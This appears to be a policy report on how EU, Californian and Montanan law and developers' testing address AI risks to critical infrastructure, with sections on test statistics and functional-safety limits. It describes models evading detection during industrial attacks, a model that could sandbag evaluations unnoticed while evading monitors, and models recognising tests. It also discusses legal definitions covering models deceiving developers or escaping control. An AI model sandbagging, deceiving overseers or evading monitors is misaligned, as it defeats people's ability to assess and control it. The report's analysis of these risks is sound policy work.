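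Models gave beginners little help in the laboratory trial, but written knowledge should be more useful for attacking an industrial plant. The trial's participants had to do delicate work by hand. In an industrial attack, the plant's own machinery does the physical work once a controller accepts a command, whatever the sender's manual skill. However, nobody has run a comparable trial with beginners and industrial equipment.

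It is also unclear how large a model has to be to supply the missing knowledge. A bigger model usually stores more facts, but a smaller one with internet access can look up a manual, as Claude did in Mexico. Kaspersky expects industrial companies to disclose more of this knowledge by asking public models for help with technical problems. That would help attackers only if somebody stole those conversations or developers trained later models on them.

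Attackers still need engineering knowledge, which gives defenders some protection, mostly because every plant is different and an attacker's mistakes can reveal the attack. That protection was much stronger when attackers had to spend years in an industry to learn the engineering that applies across plants.

### What nobody has yet shown against a defended plant

At a well-defended plant, people watch for intruders, unusual commands set off alarms, and staff can disconnect the network and run equipment by hand. Some safety devices don't depend on software. For example, a mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the controller's instructions are.

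The newer Mythos Preview finished a seven-step attack in 30% of attempts when nobody was watching. If each step had also had an independent 5% chance of alerting someone who could stop the attack, the success rate would have fallen to about 21% (0.3 × 0.95^7). With a 20% chance per step, it would have fallen to about 6%. A failed attempt would also warn the operator, so the attacker couldn't simply keep trying.

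The real chances are unknown. Booz Allen says that its countermeasures reduced the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95% in its own tests, but it sells such a product. Infocom reports that in Booz Allen's industrial study, the models became harder to detect when they used the equipment's normal commands and trusted connections. A 16-minute attack also leaves a person little time to notice an alarm, understand it and respond.

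AISI says its results can't establish whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it is developing simulations with active defences. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. In RAND's tests, one model used progress another model had already made, which saved time and money. If that happens at a real plant, a defender who repels a frontier model but doesn't clean up properly could leave a way in for a cheaper one.

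A convincing test would start the model outside the network with no passwords and have trained staff on duty inside. The model would have to put the process into a dangerous state while independent safety devices were working. AISI's simulations left out the initial break-in and the defenders. Booz Allen included real equipment and some defences, but a person approved each dangerous action and the robotic arm moved safely. The attack in Mexico faced real defences and failed to get past a password.

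## Do laws attach duties to the model, the developer or the use?

Existing laws differ in whether they attach duties to the model, the developer or the use. The EU regulates both large models and particular uses. California regulates the developers of very large models, and Montana regulates operators who let AI control critical infrastructure. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the biggest AI companies as organisations, whatever they build.

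### High-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts strict duties on high-risk systems, and a model's size plays no part in deciding which systems those are. According to the text of *Article 6* on the European Commission's website, an AI system is high-risk if it fits either of these descriptions:

- It is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside assessment of that product before sale.
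- Its intended use appears in Annex III, a list at the end of the Act.

Much of Annex III concerns people's rights, with entries for education, border control and the courts, but its entry on infrastructure applies the deployment view to a short list of places. RTR, an Austrian regulator, summarises that entry as covering safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the Act's *Recital 55*, reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, these components are included because their failure could endanger life and health on a large scale and seriously disrupt society and the economy.

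Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. It must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, make the system accurate and secure, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, such as a water company, must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the system's logs.

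A company can become a provider without training a model. If it sells a general-purpose chat model as a safety system for substations, it takes on the provider's duties, even if the model's developer never intended that use. But the duties apply only to AI, and the Act's definition excludes software that follows rules written entirely by engineers, such as Boeing's MCAS, even when it controls a dangerous machine.

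### What counts as a safety component

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. According to its preamble, a system has a safety function only if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system meant solely for automation, efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify, even if it is part of a regulated product.

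A lot therefore depends on how the seller describes a program that doses chlorine at a waterworks. The program appears to have a safety purpose, because chlorine kills germs and so protects people from disease. But a seller could market the same program as a way to save chemicals and staff time, and argue that it only automates a process. A wrong dose would poison the same people under either description. The seller makes the first decision, though a regulator might well reject the seller's description.

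The European Commission has tried to make the boundary clearer with draft examples, which it may still change. These come from its page on *Critical Infrastructure*:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| A pressure sensor that uses AI in a drinking-water network | A tool that predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance |
| A system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | A system that analyses traffic flow but doesn't change the lights |
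| A system that detects anomalies in an electricity grid to support decisions about load or shutdowns | A system that warns a grid's control room of likely outages |
| A translation tool that helps transport staff talk to drivers and passengers | A forecast of imbalances in the grid, at 15-minute intervals |

The last row shows that the EU doesn't rank systems by how much damage their failure could do. The Commission acknowledges that a bad forecast could affect grid stability and cause problems with the electricity supply. It still doesn't class the forecasting system as high-risk, because it sees no direct link between the system and the harm. The translation tool is high-risk because clear communication contributes to the safety of public transport.

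The two grid-monitoring systems are also hard to tell apart. Both detect something unusual and leave the decision to a person. The Commission treats the outage warning as one precaution among several, and says the grid can operate safely without it. That reasoning holds only while staff keep up the other precautions. If they come to rely on the warnings, the system becomes more important to safety even though its official purpose stays the same.

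An Annex III system can also be exempt from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". The provider makes this judgement too, but must document its reasoning and register the system.

Many machines are subject to other laws instead. The 2026 amendment moved machinery, including most industrial robots, into a part of the Act where most of the duties don't apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. Aircraft and road vehicles already had a similar arrangement. Mueller recommends separate rules for each industry, which let specialists deal with each kind of machine. But specialists can approve a system without finding its worst fault, as happened with the 737 MAX.

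### Large models in the EU

The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 51*, a model is in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

The Commission can also designate a smaller general-purpose model, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. In doing so, it must consider the criteria in *Annex XIII*, reproduced by the compliance company Prighter. These include the number of parameters, the training data, the amount of computation, and the kinds of input and output the model can handle. The annex also lists test results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users.

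Autonomy and access to tools bring some of the deployment view into a rule about models. Sharkey and colleagues would call them affordances, or at least say that they depend on affordances. But the same model may have no tools in one product and full control of a computer in another. If its developer publishes the weights, anyone can connect it to tools that the Commission didn't know about when it assessed the model. The Commission would therefore have to consider the tools people could plausibly give the model as well as those it already has.

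The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. Compute has become a weaker predictor as training methods have improved, so the power to designate smaller models matters more than it did when the EU wrote the Act. The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold without a new law.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, but can contest the presumption by arguing that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. If the Commission has designated a model individually, *Article 52* lets the developer request a reassessment after six months, provided it has new reasons. The threshold works much like the initial filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, except that a model above the threshold keeps its status unless the developer persuades the Commission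 otherwise.

The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. The developer must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties apply whether or not a customer has connected the model to anything. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers lists cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks to assess, so it covers a model that takes control of equipment.

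### The model duties came first

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Most high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including water and electricity, now begin on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for products and their safety components begin on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament and Council blame delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

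As a result, the developer of a large chat model can already face a fine under the Act, while a company selling an AI system that controls a town's water has until late 2027 to comply. The delay was for administrative reasons, not because the EU had adopted the scale view. It is easier to supervise a few model developers from one office in Brussels than to prepare standards and inspectors for thousands of products in 27 countries.

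A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can also keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A chlorine controller launched in November 2027 could therefore be sold to hundreds of privately run waterworks over the next few years without triggering the new duties. The rule also gives the manufacturer a reason not to redesign the controller, even if a redesign would make it safer.

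### California's two bills

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological models) to tell the federal government about their training plans, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. The order mostly let the government collect information, and President Trump could revoke it without a vote in Congress.

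California then tried to go further with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. A later amendment limited it to models whose training compute cost at least $100 million. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, developers would have had to submit plans for preventing "critical harms", meaning certain events that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Developers would also have had a duty to take reasonable care, and the state's attorney general could have sued them for damages if they failed to do so and serious harm followed.

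Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he criticized the bill for ignoring whether a model was deployed in a high-risk setting, which is also the main objection of people who think AI risk depends on where a model is deployed.

A year later he signed SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as the first state law specifically about frontier AI safety and transparency. It took effect on January 1, 2026. Like SB 1047, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of deployment setting. The main difference is that SB 53 requires much less of developers. They mostly have to publish and report, whereas SB 1047 would have made them liable for carelessness. The law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of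 the same law.

California's SB 53, listed in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two levels of duties. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions when it releases the model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

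A developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates, has to do more:

- It must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and then follow it.
- When it releases a model, it must summarise the risk assessments it made and say how far outside evaluators were involved.
- It must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

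The last duty matters because most of the worrying behaviour in Mythos and in the July 2026 incidents happened before release. However, the law lets each company decide what level of capability would be dangerous and which precautions to take, rather than setting a safety standard. If a company breaks its own plan, the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers don't face this fine.

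### Which catastrophes SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But the harm has to come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human supervision, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
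- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore covers several dangers that the strong deployment view leaves out, including weapons advice from a model that is not connected to any machine. It also covers a model that breaks into a power station by itself.

California's definition of catastrophe probably doesn't cover an accidental error by a model that has permission to control equipment. Suppose a grid operator puts a frontier model in charge of a substation, and the model misreads a sensor and cuts the power to a hospital. Even if more than 50 people die, the model hasn't carried out a cyberattack or committed a listed crime, and it hasn't escaped anyone's control. The definition would therefore exclude the kind of accident that killed 346 people on two 737 MAX flights.

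SB 53's definition may also exclude hacking that a person directs. The attacker who used Claude against the Mexican water utility chose the victims and ran the operation. If that attack had reached the pumps and killed many people, the attacker's supervision might have kept it outside the definition, even though the model did most of the technical work. A company following the law closely could therefore give less attention to this danger than to a model hacking on its own initiative, although people have usually directed the recorded attacks on industrial equipment.

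The rules on reporting incidents are narrow too. A developer must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a loss of control, only if someone dies or is injured. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk. Deception by a model is reportable if the model deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. It also began during a hacking test, so lawyers could argue over whether the law required a report. OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, but a law meant to give early warning shouldn't depend on developers choosing to disclose.

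In SB 53, the legislature states that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that new laws may then be necessary. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, though only the legislature could change them. The law also lets developers comply by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, if California approves it.

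New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and also applies to large frontier developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

### Montana's duty on infrastructure operators

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applies when AI controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, whatever the size of the model. The governor signed it on April 16, 2025, according to the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025).

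The act takes its list of facilities from an older law against trespassing, *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025) in the Montana Code Annotated. The list has 22 categories, including substations, water treatment plants, chemical factories, dams, prisons and radio transmitters. It leaves out banks and hospitals, so it wouldn't cover an AI system that ran a payment network. The list is a convenient starting point, but it doesn't cover everything on which many lives depend.

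The operator's only duty is to write a "reasonable" risk management policy that takes account of a recognised AI standard. The operator must do this "after deploying the system", but the act sets no deadline, so an AI system could run a dam for months before the operator writes the policy. The act also sets no penalty and names no agency to check the policy.

An earlier version of the bill, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212*, would have required operators to be able to switch off the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a backup plan every year. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators removed the shutdown requirement before passing the bill. That requirement would have improved safety more than a written policy, provided that operators also trained people to take over. Neither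 the Uber operator nor the pilots of the two airliners managed to correct the software in time.

The definition of a covered system causes another difficulty. The AI must make, or be a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". *2-10-203. Definitions* (2025), the Montana Code Annotated's list of terms for the act, doesn't define that term. Other state bills use similar language for decisions about jobs, loans and insurance. Setting a chlorine dose isn't that sort of decision, even though it has consequences. The act also excludes systems that perform a "narrow procedural task", which is almost word for word the exemption in the EU's Article 6. An operator could argue that setting a chlorine dose is such a task.

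Another exclusion covers technology, such as chatbots, that communicates in natural language to inform users, make recommendations or generate content, if its terms of use prohibit unlawful content. A model that directly operates a substation's switches probably falls outside this exclusion, but one that tells an engineer which switches to operate may fall within it, even if the engineer always follows the advice.

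Most of the act instead protects people's right to own and use computers. Any state restriction on lawful private computing must be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, which would make it harder for Montana to adopt a compute threshold. The act lists requiring a risk policy where AI controls critical infrastructure as one compelling interest. It therefore follows the deployment view both in what it regulates and in what it discourages the state from regulating, but it requires so little of operators that it is a poor test of whether that approach works.

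### Regulating the developer as a company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think models and uses both change too quickly to be good targets for rules. They would regulate the biggest spenders on advanced AI, with duties that could range from publishing information to undergoing inspections as intensive as those at nuclear power plants.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug companies, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them after release. Regulators can approve each drug because it doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because its products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail.

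Some risks don't come from any single model. A spy could steal a valuable training method, or an employee could sabotage a company's safety systems. A company could also quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to approve dangerous experiments. Models can be dangerous in combination, as Hooker also argued, for example if one can act independently and another can explain how to make a biological weapon.

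A rule about companies would also avoid arguments over what counts as a model. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version, but developers modify their models all the time. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require reports at regular intervals and before any major decision likely to increase capability or risk. Regulating companies would also avoid disputes over how to count training compute. SB 53, unlike the EU's rules, doesn't mention the compute used to make synthetic data, so a developer could get different totals for the same model under the two sets of rules.

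If a law imposed duties on any company whose model showed a dangerous ability, companies would have a reason not to test for one. Spending is harder to ignore, and most large companies already track it.

SB 53 is partly an entity-based law. A large model triggers it, but many of its duties concern the company's conduct, and the heaviest ones depend on revenue. Revenue is a worse basis for those duties than research spending, because a new company could raise several billion dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it had many customers. SB 53 would impose only the lighter duties on that company, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would cover it fully.

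If a company split into several smaller ones to avoid the rules, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, courts and regulators would already know how to treat them as one, and the split would be obvious because only a few companies are near the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to companies that spend far less than the threshold. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

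They also object to the burden of regulating uses. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required paperwork for any AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that even an employer advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the website's algorithm. This is a fair criticism of laws about "consequential decisions", but it has little force against a duty on waterworks and substations, because there are far fewer of them and their operators are used to safety rules.

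Regulating AI developers would have worked well for the July 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's models, because the duties would have applied to the company's own tests, whatever the model's size. Such regulation would not help when a waterworks buys a badly designed controller from a small manufacturer.

### Five cases

The table compares three of the laws, assuming that the EU's postponed duties have begun, all the systems are on the EU market, the chlorine controller uses machine learning, and the large model's developer has more than $500 million in revenue.

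| Case | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Montana act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small controller that doses chlorine | High-risk if its purpose is safety; duties on its provider and the waterworks | Not covered | Unclear; the operator may have to write a policy |
| A chat model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, without tools | Systemic-risk duties on the developer | Developer covered | Not covered |
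| The same model, contracted to run a substation | Systemic-risk duties, and probably high-risk duties too | Developer covered, but honest errors probably don't count as catastrophic risk | The operator probably has to write a policy |
| The same model, breaking into a plant | Systemic-risk duties on the developer; not a high-risk use | Developer covered, if the model acts without human supervision | No useful duty |
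| A small biological model | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The EU Act covers the most cases because it regulates both models and uses. Its main gap is small biological models. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models as posing systemic risk, and a tool that designs molecules doesn't do a wide enough range of tasks to qualify. Designing molecules isn't one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III either, and the Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research.

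The drug-discovery system that proposed nerve agents would therefore fall outside all three laws, as it would have fallen outside Biden's order. Rules on who may buy dangerous chemicals or order synthetic DNA could still stop someone from using such a system's designs, even if those rules don't mention AI.

SB 53 does not cover the chlorine controller. At the substation, it puts duties on the model's developer but none on the operator, who chooses the alarms and backup equipment. Montana's act covers the substation operator and may cover the waterworks, but it does not apply to the other three cases.

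All three would also fail to cover an attack in which a small general-purpose model, helped by good attack software, broke into a waterworks that had left its controllers open to the internet. The model would be below both compute thresholds, and the waterworks might not use any AI.

### Why intended use cannot catch a break-in

In the EU, a provider must decide whether its system is high-risk before putting it on the market. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that a system can be high-risk under Annex III only if its intended purpose matches a listed use. The provider therefore can't base this decision on a target that an intruder chooses later without the provider's knowledge.

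If the Mexican attack had happened in the EU after December 2027, Claude would not have counted as a high-risk system. Anthropic offers Claude as a general assistant, so controlling a water supply isn't its intended purpose. The utility hadn't deployed an AI system in its plant, so it had no purpose to declare. Only the attacker intended to use Claude against the utility, and an attacker wouldn't declare that. Declaring it wouldn't have made Claude high-risk anyway, because the infrastructure entry covers only safety components, and an attack on a water supply has the opposite purpose.

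Montana's act defines a deployer as anyone who "utilizes" an AI system, so in an attack that uses AI, the duty to write a risk management policy would most plausibly fall on the attacker.

In another area, EU lawmakers have already based a rule on more than a system's intended purpose. The Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. According to the European Parliament and Council, the ban covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers systems for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions.

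A similar rule for hacking would be harder to write. An image generator can refuse to undress people and still be useful for nearly everything else. But a model must find flaws in software to help repair them, and any model good enough at this could foreseeably help an attacker too. Regulators would have to decide how much skill was too much, which would require measuring the model's ability. A test based on foreseeable misuse would thus lead them to examine capable models before anyone had connected them to an industrial plant.

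The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, sets security requirements for products with digital components, which can include a plant's industrial controllers even if they contain no AI. These requirements apply regardless of the intended purpose of an intruder's software.

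## What should be tested: the model or the system it runs?

AI developers test a model for a dangerous ability to find out what somebody could do with it, and a single success can settle the question. Industrial engineers need to know how often a system will do something dangerous, so testing the chlorine pump at a waterworks requires a very long run without a failure.

| | Scale view | Deployment view |
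|---|---|---|
| What testers examine | A model, before anyone has chosen its use | A model or other program together with its equipment, limits and staff at a particular site |
| Question | Could someone use this to cause a disaster? | How often will this system fail dangerously? |
| Pass mark | The model stays below a set level of ability, or the developer's safeguards are good enough | The rate of dangerous failures stays below a set limit |

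### From a task to a decision

The largest developers publish policies that link test results to safeguards. Anthropic describes its policy as a set of "if-then" commitments: if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, then the company should introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels, High and Critical. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One of the cyber levels refers to zero-day exploits, which are attacks that use flaws unknown to the software's maker.

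| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in making a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without human help when connected to laboratory equipment |
| Hacking | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Develops zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general goal |

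OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level it also requires them during development.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, likewise distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with new ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 commits the company to at least its "ASL-3" protections, a package of filters and security measures, once a model reaches the thresholds for these weapons. Version 3.0 also recommends that developers at certain thresholds give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become much more likely, but Anthropic promises only to strive for this. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal level for hacking and listed it as an ability to keep investigating. Hacking was still one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, so a developer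 can hold back a model for reasons other than a formal level.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best public example of how a test result becomes a decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes most of the steps:

1. OpenAI ran the model on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%.
2. OpenAI was concerned that Astra had already met some of the material in training. It built a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws along the way.
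3. Experts set Astra to work on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both. One of its attacks escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.
4. On August 7, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. On September 1 it concluded that Astra had reached it.
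5. OpenAI judged that its new safeguards were sufficient and released the model two days later.

Tests of this kind go out of date quickly. OpenAI's models scored 27% in August 2025 and 76% in November on an exercise that requires breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

OpenAI's rating of Astra as Critical was a judgement based on more than any single score. The company sets "indicative" scores in advance, but a group of its leaders weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and management decides. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). This is a large improvement, but someone still has to judge whether 38% shows a critical level of skill.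 The experts' targets were a browser and an operating system, so their results show that Astra is very good at hacking but are only indirect evidence that it could get into a power station.

The 2025 framework called for a halt to further development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, the company paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements and continued the rest. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that month. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the changes, but it has a conflict of interest because it sets the pass mark, runs the test and can revise the rules.

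Biological tests are harder to interpret than hacking tests. In a hacking test, the model can carry out the actual attack on a copy of the target, so success shows that it has the ability. Nobody can ethically run the equivalent test with a biological weapon. OpenAI tests a model's knowledge of five stages, from the idea to the release, including how to solve laboratory problems, and sometimes adds laboratory studies with harmless substitutes. A model that does badly on these questions probably can't help a novice much. But, as the trial with 153 beginners suggests, a high score doesn't show that it can. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU rules, likewise says that some tests can help rule out a level of ability, but that passing them doesn't establish it.

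### Why testers give the model generous tools

OpenAI tests its models at their most powerful settings, with the best available scaffolds (also called harnesses). It uses a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. These conditions are meant to match what a determined attacker could achieve by finding good tools and getting around refusals.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can also retrain it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company trained it to be as dangerous as they could, once on biology tasks with web browsing and once on hacking exercises. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that is below OpenAI's High capability level in both fields. This is much better evidence than a test of the ordinary model would have been, because OpenAI can't recall or repair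 the copies that people have downloaded.

Even generous tests can underestimate what a model can do, because someone may invent a better scaffold after release. Booz Allen did this and brought a model ranked 15th up to the level of Mythos. OpenAI therefore treats each result as a lower bound on what people might later do with the model.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform in tests without them noticing. This doesn't show that Astra sandbagged the tests for its own safety rating, and a model rated Critical clearly didn't hide much of its hacking skill. Sandbagging is more of a worry when a model scores just below the threshold for a higher rating. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*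 reports that OpenAI is still concerned that models can recognise a test and change their behaviour.

Supporters of the deployment view can object that these tests are run under conditions few customers will have. OpenAI's Critical rating applies to Astra "with the right tools and access", and its published hacking scores come from a version with special access for security work, not the ordinary product. This is a fair reason not to treat the rating as the risk from every copy of Astra in everyday use, such as summarising email. But the developer needs to know the worst case to decide who gets the special access and how well to guard the weights.

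### What ten attempts can establish

Hacking tests often consist of very few attempts because long attempts are expensive. The largest budget in the British simulations was 100 million tokens per attempt, so 300 attempts at that budget would take 30 billion tokens.

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that remains plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

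**upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large**

| Test result | True success rates compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 3 successes in 10 | About 7% to 65% (95% interval) |
| 2 successes in 10 | About 3% to 56% (95% interval) |
| 0 in 10 | Up to about 26% (one-sided 95% limit) |
| 0 in 100 | Up to about 3% (one-sided 95% limit) |
| 0 in 300 | Up to about 1% (one-sided 95% limit) |

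Small differences between models therefore mean little. Published accounts disagree on whether GPT-5.5 finished the simulated corporate attack in two or three of its ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives two. The uncertainty ranges for two and three successes overlap almost completely, so the disagreement hardly matters.

If one version of a model fails all ten attempts at a task and the next succeeds in three of ten, that is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If the two versions were equally good and three of the twenty attempts succeeded, all three successes would belong to the newer version about one time in ten.

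Ten failed attempts are far too few to show that a model is safe, although one success in ten would be enough to raise an alarm. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. An attacker who could use that model to make 50 attempts without being stopped would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Repeating a test reduces only the error due to chance. If the testers chose a poor scaffold, 300 failures with it are weak evidence of what the model would do with a better one.

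### How engineers set a pass mark for a system

Engineers who test a machine usually begin with a hazard analysis. At the waterworks, they would list how each function could fail. The pump might add no chlorine, too little, too much, or the right amount at the wrong time. For each fault, they would work out the possible causes, who could get hurt and what would stop it.

They then decide how rare the worst outcomes have to be and add safety functions to achieve this, such as a device that stops the pump when the chlorine in the water rises too high. This approach is called functional safety. Its general standard for electronic equipment, IEC 61508, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, each level sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures:

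| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free testing needed to show this | Time for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10^-5 | 3 × 10^5 hours | 34 years |
| 2 | Below 10^-6 | 3 × 10^6 hours | 340 years |
| 3 | Below 10^-7 | 3 × 10^7 hours | 3,400 years |
| 4 | Below 10^-8 | 3 × 10^8 hours | 34,000 years |

The required level depends on the plant. The same shut-off device might need level 1 where a large reservoir would dilute an overdose and level 3 where the water goes straight to a city. A tester who had only the pump's software, or the model inside it, could not know which level to apply.

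ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, also sets its strictest hardware target below 10^-8 failures an hour. It rates a hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and whether people could still avoid the accident. If a manufacturer expects too much of the driver in the third rating, as Boeing did of its pilots, it will choose too low a safety level.

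Other industries also set limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen less than once per billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

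Such a limit lets us measure how far a system exceeds it. Assuming each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the FAA's forecast of more than 15 fatal crashes for the unrepaired 737 MAX fleet works out to about 3.5 per 100 million hours, or 35 times the limit.

Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies had no comparable limits on risk. They would like companies to set some and use them to choose capability levels. For example, a company could decide how much it is willing to raise the chance of a terrorist acquiring a biological weapon, and then work out which capabilities would raise it by more than that. But they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for such decisions.

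### Why testing can't prove a very low failure rate

The testing times in the table come from the same arithmetic as the ten hacking attempts. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit takes:

**failure-free hours = −ln(0.05) ÷ limit, or about 3 ÷ limit**

For a rate of 10^-8 failures an hour, this is about 3 × 10^8 hours, or 34,000 years for one unit. Testing a thousand identical units would take 34 years, provided they ran under a realistic variety of conditions and nobody changed the design.

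Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this method to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car was no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo has since driven almost that far. But Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes a constant failure rate, and Waymo kept updating its software.

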